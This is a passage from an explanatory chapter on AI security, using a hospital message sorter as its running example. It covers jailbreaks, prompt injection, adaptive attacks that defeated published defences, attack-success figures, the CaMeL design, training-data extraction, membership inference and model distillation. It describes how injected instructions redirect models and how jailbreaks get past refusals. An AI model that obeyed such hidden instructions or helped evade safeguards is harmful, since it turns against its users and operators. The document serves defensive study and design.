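A model trained on clean data and run on a secure server can still be attacked through what outsiders send it. Any patient with an account can write to the hospital's message sorter, so an attacker needs only an account and time to try different messages. These attacks include adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which differ in who writes the hostile text, which rule it breaks and whom it harms.

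### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that makes a model give a wrong answer to the question it was built to answer. The attacker might supply a photograph with changes too faint to see or a spam email with odd spellings. The attack affects only the accuracy of the answer, and it harms whoever relies on that answer. For example, if a patient finds that an odd phrase makes a model rate their repeat prescriptions as urgent, every patient behind them in the queue waits longer.

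In a jailbreak, the user of a model tries to make it break the rules its developer set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly concern material that could harm the public, such as help with weapons. The victims are people other than the user, who gets what they asked for.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user has usually hidden instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The harm falls on the user or their employer, for example when the model sends private data to a stranger or deletes files. At the hospital, the model is supposed to follow the hospital's instructions, so a patient who writes a command to the model in a message is injecting a prompt, even though the patient is a legitimate user of the portal.

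### Ordinary error and robust error

Ordinary error is the share of inputs that a model gets wrong as they arrive. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed alteration causes a mistake. For a model *f*, an input *x* with correct answer *y*, and a set *A(x)* of allowed alterations of *x*:

ordinary error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error = P( f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in A(x) )

Leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed alteration, so robust error is never lower than ordinary error, and it is often much higher. Suppose the firm tests its sorter on 1,000 messages and finds 10 wrong ratings, an ordinary error of 1 per cent. A tester is then allowed to misspell up to two words in each message, and finds misspellings that change the ratings of another 240. The robust error is at least 25 per cent, although most misspellings of most messages do not change the rating.

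The robust error is "at least" 25 per cent because the tester cannot try every alteration. A message of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs of words, and each word can be misspelt in many ways. Each successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, so testing sets a lower limit on robust error. Only a mathematical proof can set an upper limit, because a failed search doesn't prove that an input is safe. Both limits depend on which alterations are allowed. A sorter that withstands two misspellings may fail at three, or when someone rewrites the message politely.

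### Randomised smoothing, a defence with a proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove such an upper limit for models that sort inputs into classes. Their method takes an existing classifier, shows it many copies of the same input with random noise added to each, and returns the answer that comes up most often. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives the definition of the smoothed classifier *g*:

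g(x) = the class *c* with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is the noise. The method draws it separately for every number in the input, from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. A small alteration of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies should still get the same answer. The proof turns this intuition into a distance, the certified radius:

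R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- *R* is the radius within which no alteration can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise.
- *p_A* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, A.
- *p_B* is the probability that it gets the second most common answer, B.
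- *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so their difference is about 2.56, which is then multiplied by 0.25.

The formula comes from the worst that an alteration of size *d* could do. A's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and B's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). In the example, an alteration of size 0.64, which is 1.28 times σ, could at worst bring both probabilities to exactly 50 per cent. At any smaller size, A remains more probable than B, whatever the alteration.

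Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images against alterations smaller than 0.5. The robust error for such alterations is therefore at most 51 per cent. No certified defence had worked on ImageNet before, but these alterations are tiny. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 can change one colour value in one pixel by half its range. If the attacker instead changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image equally, each changes by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

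Adding more noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius in the example to 1.28 if p_A and p_B stayed the same, but p_A would probably drop because the pictures would be harder to recognise. The method is also slow, because each answer requires many runs of the model. Those runs only estimate p_A and p_B, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

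### Why the guarantee says little about text

Noise of this kind suits pictures because a slightly altered picture still shows the same thing. In text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" should change the rating completely, while paraphrasing the whole message should leave the rating as it was, even though it changes nearly every number the model receives.

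A developer could add the noise to the list of numbers that a model uses to represent each token. But an attacker has to replace one token with another, and the new token's numbers may lie far outside the certified radius. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the usual noise certifies only a region with the same radius in every direction, and researchers have extended the method to regions of other shapes. Nobody has a formula for the region that matters to the hospital, which contains every message that a nurse would rate the same way.

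Prompt injection is even further outside the guarantee, because the attacker can add whole paragraphs rather than just make small changes. For language models, developers have therefore mostly had to rely on defences without proven guarantees, and on tests of how well those defences work.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Many of those tests used a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

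| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

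The prompt defences mark which text to trust or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material. They stopped about 99 per cent of the old attacks in one standard test. MetaSecAlign is a model trained on examples of injections. Its developers reported that 2 per cent of attacks succeeded on the same test, but the adapted attacks raised that to 96 per cent. Filters, which are separate programs that flag suspicious text, failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of harmless text.

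The attack on Data Sentinel is the closest to the hospital's case. This defence gives a model a secret word to repeat while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The attack got past this check and made a model that was supposed to judge a text's mood check it for spam instead, or the reverse, with more than 80 per cent accuracy at the wrong task. A message sorter under a similar attack would still produce ratings in the usual format, so the format would not alert the hospital.

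More than 500 people took part in an attack contest. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. A developer that tests only with software will therefore probably miss attacks that people can find.

The results have limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which a patient writing to a hospital would not have. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. They accept that filters block some careless or opportunistic attacks, and a defence that takes an attacker a week of work to break may still be worth having. The study's percentages also come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the 12 defences.

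A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is still weak evidence of security. It shows only that the defence stops those attacks, which its designers may have used to build it. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an Anthropic coding agent that resisted every attack in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios but then failed against a researcher's targeted attack roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample.

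Training on more examples of prompt injection doesn't necessarily make agents more secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which it made them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Image researchers learned long ago that training on stored attacks fails quickly, and that attacks must be generated anew as the model learns. OpenAI now does something similar for language models. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already topped out on common robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker through self-play to find new weaknesses before release.

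### Results from late 2026

Recent models resist attack much better than those of a year or two ago, at least in published tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which takes its figures from an October safety report, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13 per cent of injections hidden in outside material. In both cases, the model's developer wrote the tests.

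Outside testers' results vary more widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* places prompt injections in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data or does other damage.

| Model | Tester and attack | Attack success |
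|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan, jailbreaks | 1.4% chemical, 2.9% biological |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan, jailbreaks | 5.7% chemical, 6.2% biological |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor, prompt injection | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor, prompt injection | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor, prompt injection | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor, prompt injection | 91.4% |

PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial reason to find attacks that work; OpenAI has the opposite incentive. The margins of error in its test are also wide: the 10.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 could be as low as 5.8 or as high as 14.2, so the test does not clearly separate that model from GPT-6 Astra. But the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can probably reduce its exposure more by choosing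 the model carefully than by adding a filter to a weak one.

Some testers report how much an attack costs instead of how often it succeeds. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost is easier than a success rate to compare with the attackers' budgets on RAND's scale, where even an amateur has up to $1,000.

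### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate means little unless the tester states how many attempts it covers. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
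|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Even if a vendor truthfully advertises that its product stops 99 per cent of attacks, an attacker who uses a script to make 500 attempts in an afternoon would almost certainly get in.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single injection succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent. Independent attempts would have reached that figure after about eight. The most likely explanation is that injections succeed almost at once in some situations and hardly ever in others. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger of persistence when *p* is an average over easy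 and hard cases. It can also understate that danger, because attackers learn from each failure and improve the next attempt.

The same report shows how much the setting matters. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Safeguards made the screen-based attack less successful, but it still succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt.

Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 had 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attack attempts on a range of models. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, had any success. Many of the others may have given up early, and skill probably explains much of the remaining difference. The average success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what either a casual attacker or an expert would achieve, and the hospital has to consider both.

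### Whether anyone can remove prompt injection

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which someone typed a command into a web form and the database carried it out. Programmers learned to fix it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that language models will ever get such a fix, because they read instructions and other text as one sequence.

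Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, makes an attack harder but does not create a boundary that the model must obey. David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its powers for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he sees no way to fix a language model, so he would limit the damage an attack can do.

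He is also sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He points to the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when many websites already depended on unprotected databases. Companies are now rushing to add language models to their products in much the same way.

The argument is about the model itself and leaves open whether a system built around it can be safe. David C himself recommends securing the system with ordinary software rules that restrict what it can do, whatever the model produces. He also passes on a principle from a discussion between two developers, that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to those of that person. A company would not let a stranger delete its files, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to delete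 them either.

### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zürich proposed in 2025, puts this into practice with two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how they divide the work:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, for example to find the latest invoice in the inbox and send it to the accountant.
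2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted emails and picks out what the plan needs. It has no access to tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules.

An attacker can still put an instruction in an email, and the quarantined model may follow it. But the privileged model never reads the email, so its plan doesn't change. If the quarantined model returns an attacker's address instead of the accountant's, the program detects that the address came from an untrusted email and does not send the invoice there.

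CaMeL can allow an email to one address and block the same email to another, depending on where the address came from. A list of permitted tools gives less protection, because if a system may send email at all, an injected instruction can use a plausible email to leak data, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Somebody still has to write CaMeL's rules and get them right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because Python's flexible features make it hard to check a plan fully before it runs.

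CaMeL makes agents moderately less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed it, report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77 per cent of tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls the performance "comparable" and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the test's injections.

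The loss is worse than average for some uses. The design works well for tasks that a user can specify in advance, but poorly for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan then depends on untrusted text. Many people want agents for such requests. Other safeguards also prevent legitimate uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, fields in which the same knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers.

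### Limiting what the message sorter can do

The message sorter is much easier to protect than an office agent because it only needs to read one message and return one of a few ratings. The firm can give it no tools, have the surrounding software accept only the words "urgent", "soon" and "routine", and send any other answer to a nurse. A jailbreak is then pointless, because nobody can get weapons advice from a model whose only visible output is one of three words. Prompt injection can't leak or delete records either.

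The firm should also have the model read each message separately. If the model ranks 50 messages in one prompt, an instruction in one of them can lower the ranking of the other 49. Ranking by comparison may be more accurate, so reading messages separately could make the ranking somewhat worse, and the firm would have to measure by how much.

Even then, a patient can manipulate the rating of their own message. CaMeL's separation cannot prevent this, because the rating has to depend on the untrusted text. Most patients who try will want to move up the queue, which they could also do by lying about chest pain, and that lie would work just as well on a nurse. A false "routine" rating is rarer but more dangerous, and could happen if someone else has access to the patient's account or if the patient pastes in a letter that contains hidden text.

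The surrounding software can reduce that danger with a fixed rule, such as sending every message that mentions chest pain, breathlessness or suicide to a nurse at once, whatever the model's rating. The rule will miss patients who describe these symptoms in other words, and it will flag some who mention last year's chest pain. But it can only raise a message's priority, so nobody can use it to delay a message by giving the model instructions.

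The hospital can also make repeated attempts slower and less informative. If the portal doesn't show patients their rating, an attacker can't easily tell which wording worked, though they may guess from how quickly someone replies. A limit of five messages a day would stretch 100 attempts over 20 days. A sixth message still has to reach a person, since a frightened patient may have good reason to send it.

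The risk grows when the hospital asks for more features, such as having the model look up the patient's record and book appointments. By the principle David C recommends, the model should then be able to do only what the patient could do through the portal: see the parts of the record open to that patient and book slots in that patient's name. The booking software must enforce this itself, using the account that sent the message and not a name the model has read in the text. A mother who writes from her own account about her son's appointment will have to wait for a receptionist, unless the hospital has already linked the two accounts.

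## What a model gives away through its answers

A person with normal access to a model can extract information from it by sending questions and keeping the answers. Unlike stealing a weights file or hiding instructions in an email, this doesn't require getting past a protection first. The answers can repeat private text from the training data or contain clues that a particular record was in it. A competitor who collects enough answers can also use them to train a copy of the model.

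### Training text that comes back word for word

A language model learns general patterns from most of its training documents, but it can also memorise a passage word for word, especially if the passage appears many times. Researchers call it extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce a memorised passage.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only long passages that matched a book almost word for word. In single runs on the first Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of the book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 per cent, Grok 3 70.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 4.0 per cent. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. The researchers had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

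A famous novel is probably close to the worst case, because the web is full of copies and quotations. The team tried eleven books in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The harm falls on authors and publishers, and courts disagree about the remedy. A German court ruled that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy, though that ruling was under appeal when the study came out. US judges found in two cases that training can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction.

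A capable model can also produce a passage it has not memorised, because it can predict some text it has never seen or copy text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the passage with similar text from outside the training data. The passage counts as extracted only if the model is clearly more likely to generate it than would be expected from the comparison text.

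For patients, the main question is what a stranger or a relative could find out about them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They then had it write notes about particular patients, varying how much the person asking already knew about each one.

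Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, job and marital status, got almost no training text from the model and could guess sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. An appointment reminder, which a billing clerk or a husband could easily have, gives the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice. For someone with those details, 95.9 per cent of the generated notes contained text from the patient's real notes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the output scored 0.91 for separating patients with an abortion diagnosis from those without one, and 0.82 for HIV.

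The researchers compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in the training data, to check that the model was not just guessing from age and sex. They found that 36 per cent of the matching text was template wording, such as headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. A count of copied words therefore overstates the harm, though it can also miss a diagnosis that the model reveals in new words. The researchers intended the study to show something near an upper limit, so they used identifiable notes and only included patients with a sensitive diagnosis in the training data.

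*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models trained on coded health records. A model that links insulin to diabetes has learned general medical knowledge, while one that produces a rare diagnosis for a particular person may have memorised that person's record. Removing names from the data helps, but *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, a paper on radiology reports, warns that a model may still memorise device identifiers, medication names or distinctive details that someone can match with other sources.

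The hospital's message sorter is fairly safe from this kind of leak as long as its only visible output is "urgent", "soon" or "routine". The protection disappears if the firm uses the same weights in a tool that drafts replies to patients. The firm should test that tool for leaks as if it were a new product, even though it has done no new training.

### Clues that a record was in the training data

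In membership inference, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on it. Even a yes-or-no answer can harm the person the record describes. Every patient in Ronaghi and colleagues' training data had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, so a correct "yes" would reveal that a patient had at least one of them. The same technique can help an author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book without permission.

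Membership inference works because models tend to predict text slightly better if they have trained on it. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so the strongest tests compare the model with many others, only some of which trained on the record. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 comparison models to find out how well such a test can do, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured success on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

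Under ordinary training conditions the test beat guessing but never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The score was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Repetition mattered more, since the test scored 0.620 on a small model trained once on each example and 0.744 when the model was trained twice on half as many examples. Developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times, so the hospital's old messages are probably more exposed than a web page used once to train the base model.

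Few attackers could afford this test on a large model, and cheaper tests often do little better than guessing. Membership inference is a minor risk for most people whose words are in a web-sized collection. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easy a record was to identify and how easy it was to extract, so a developer can't rule out one kind of leak by testing for the other.

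### Differential privacy

Tests find only the leaks that someone thinks to look for. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

- *M* is the training method, which includes some randomness, and *M(D)* is the model it produces from the data *D*.
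- *D* and *D′* are two data sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record.
- *S* is any set of possible results, for example all the models that would reveal a certain patient's diagnosis.
- *Pr* is the probability of a result, given the randomness in the training.
- *e* is the constant 2.718.
- *ε* (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probability. A smaller value gives more privacy.
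- *δ* (delta) is a small allowance by which the probability may exceed that limit.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of data sets, in both directions, and for every *S*. If ε = 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, a result that has a 1 per cent chance without a patient's record has at most about a 2.7 per cent chance with it. This also limits membership inference. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the records that were not in the data can flag at most about 2.7 per cent of those that were.

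Developers usually achieve this by capping how far each example can move the weights in a training step and then adding random noise. More noise lowers ε but makes the model worse. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), with 1 billion weights, was at its release the largest openly available language model trained this way from the start. It guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a result that has a 1 per cent chance when a given piece of text is left out of training has at most about a 7.4 per cent chance when it is included. The team tested roughly a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without this protection had shown some.

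The price was quality. Google puts the model's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

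Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer design. But the large drop in general knowledge is expected, because a method that limits the effect of each text also makes it hard to learn facts that only a few texts mention.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document, and repeated sequences count separately. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. If a secret appears in two sequences, the limit rises from e² to e⁴, and the 1 per cent chance could become 55 per cent. With three sequences, the upper limit on that chance exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer provides any protection.

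The hospital would therefore need to protect each patient rather than each message, since one patient may have written forty. The noise would also be harder to average out. VaultGemma averaged it over about 518,000 sequences in each training step, and a hospital may not have that many messages in total. Even a perfect guarantee would not stop a model from inferring things about a patient from what it learned about others. If a drug is prescribed almost only for HIV, a model can infer that a patient taking it probably has HIV without having seen that patient's record.

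### Copying the model itself

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or its behaviour by querying it. Parameters are the harder target. Many providers once returned the probability of each possible next token, but have restricted this because it could help outsiders extract parts of a model, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

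A model's behaviour is easier to copy. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from Alibaba. They could reuse each answer they had paid for. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer still needs advanced chips.

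AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Distillation becomes a security matter when someone gets a model's answers through false accounts or in breach of the provider's terms, because the provider then loses control over who has the model's abilities. The public may also be harmed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that copies made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons.

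On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
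| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies using network addresses, payment patterns and other data that outsiders can't check. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Google reported a smaller case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

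Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assessed these numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thought 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek. For the other two companies he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That is much more than the 20 billion tokens in a fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. At four bytes per token, it comes to 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about as much data as the weights of a large model. A limit on outbound traffic would not have flagged it, because the service exists to send answers to customers.

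### The September 2026 advisory and the replies

The US government took up the accusation in an April White House memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* that Z.AI alone had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

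Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that. It also says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Lambert had judged from the timing, in *How distillation is used today*, that Fable 5 probably had no effect on that model. These problems are a reason for caution about which models were trained on which others' outputs, but they don't refute the accusation of mass copying, which fits Anthropic's account.

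The main reply is that distillation is a standard technique. Chinese officials had already made this argument in talks with US officials in July, while saying they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. The agencies call the technique legitimate and useful, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competing models, but breaching a contract is different from hacking. The case against the six companies is stronger on the false accounts and disguised origins than on the training itself.

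How much the Chinese companies gained is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese developers much. Lambert thinks copied answers are most useful for getting started in a new field. After that, a developer relies increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to improve through its own attempts at tasks. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

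Token counts measure how much the companies took, not how much the copied answers improved their models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and no one has published such a comparison for the models in the advisory. On the present evidence, "one factor" seems the safer description, though it could be a large one.

### What the controls cost honest users

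Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used those categories to open accounts. But students, independent testers and very small companies are also the users least likely to have the right paperwork. The provider then has to store their identity documents, which are also a target for thieves. After the Mercor break-in, passport scans were offered for sale.

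Rate limits cap how many questions an account can ask. If Anthropic's figures are right, the average fraudulent account had only about 670 exchanges. Spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which a busy programmer could exceed in a morning. A limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers, while a higher one mostly forces the copier to open more accounts. Rate limits can also block research into leaks. Ahmed and colleagues needed more than 5,000 attempts to get GPT-4.1 to start reciting the novel. A strict limit would have kept them from finding this weakness, but someone more patient could still have found it.

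Providers can also make each answer less informative. Besides withholding token probabilities, OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, which would be especially valuable for training a copy. Without the probabilities, outside researchers find it harder to tell memorisation from good guessing. Without the full reasoning, a hospital has less evidence when it investigates why a model rated a heart attack as routine. Shorter answers give a copier less text per question, but honest users have to ask more questions.

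Detecting coordinated accounts is more precise, and it let Anthropic catch MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The signs in DeepSeek's case included identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, but a university class doing the same exercise on the department's credit card would also show all three. The provider also has to analyse what everyone sends, including patients' messages if the customer is a hospital. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, so a customer wrongly suspected by one service could come under suspicion at others.

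The agencies' most contentious advice, reported in Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026), is that providers should subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, without telling the user. If a provider with 10 million accounts wrongly suspects one in a thousand, 10,000 honest customers will get worse answers and not know why. Even with perfect detection, the benefit is uncertain. Libon and colleagues examined a defence that cut the copy's accuracy by about 40 per cent but also cut the original model's by 20 per cent. Simple cleaning of the collected answers undid a significant part of the damage to the copy. The researchers warn that such defences can create a false sense of security if their designers test them only against a copier who doesn't adapt.

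*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a gentler defense against copying. Each honest user would get answers of normal quality, but answers to different accounts would be related, so a copier who pooled them would have less variety to train on. This weakened the copies in the study's own tests, but it would not help against a copier who needs only one account.

Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent distillation completely while a provider sells API access. The provider could offer its best models only inside its own products, but then firms such as the maker of the message sorter could no longer build on them.

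If that firm builds on a larger company's API, the hospital's traffic will look suspicious. The sorter sends the same instructions thousands of times a day, always for one narrow task, which is close to Anthropic's description of a distillation attack. If the provider blocks the account, the nurses will notice and read the queue themselves, but if it secretly degrades the answers, they will keep trusting ratings that have become less accurate. The firm should tell the provider in advance what its traffic will look like, and get a written promise that the provider will refuse suspicious requests openly and never alter the answers.

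## Keeping a system working under errors, change and overload

The hospital's message sorter can fail without any attacker. New patients may write differently, a device may send a false reading, or more messages may arrive on Monday morning than the servers can handle. The nurses then see the same late or wrong ratings as after an attack. But the hospital can measure and prepare for most of these failures, because ordinary faults do not adapt to its defences.

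### When patients write differently

A model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. Engineers call it distribution shift when the inputs change. The hospital might take over a clinic with much older patients, or patients might start dictating messages to their phones. The ratings can then get worse without any error message, because the software is working as before.

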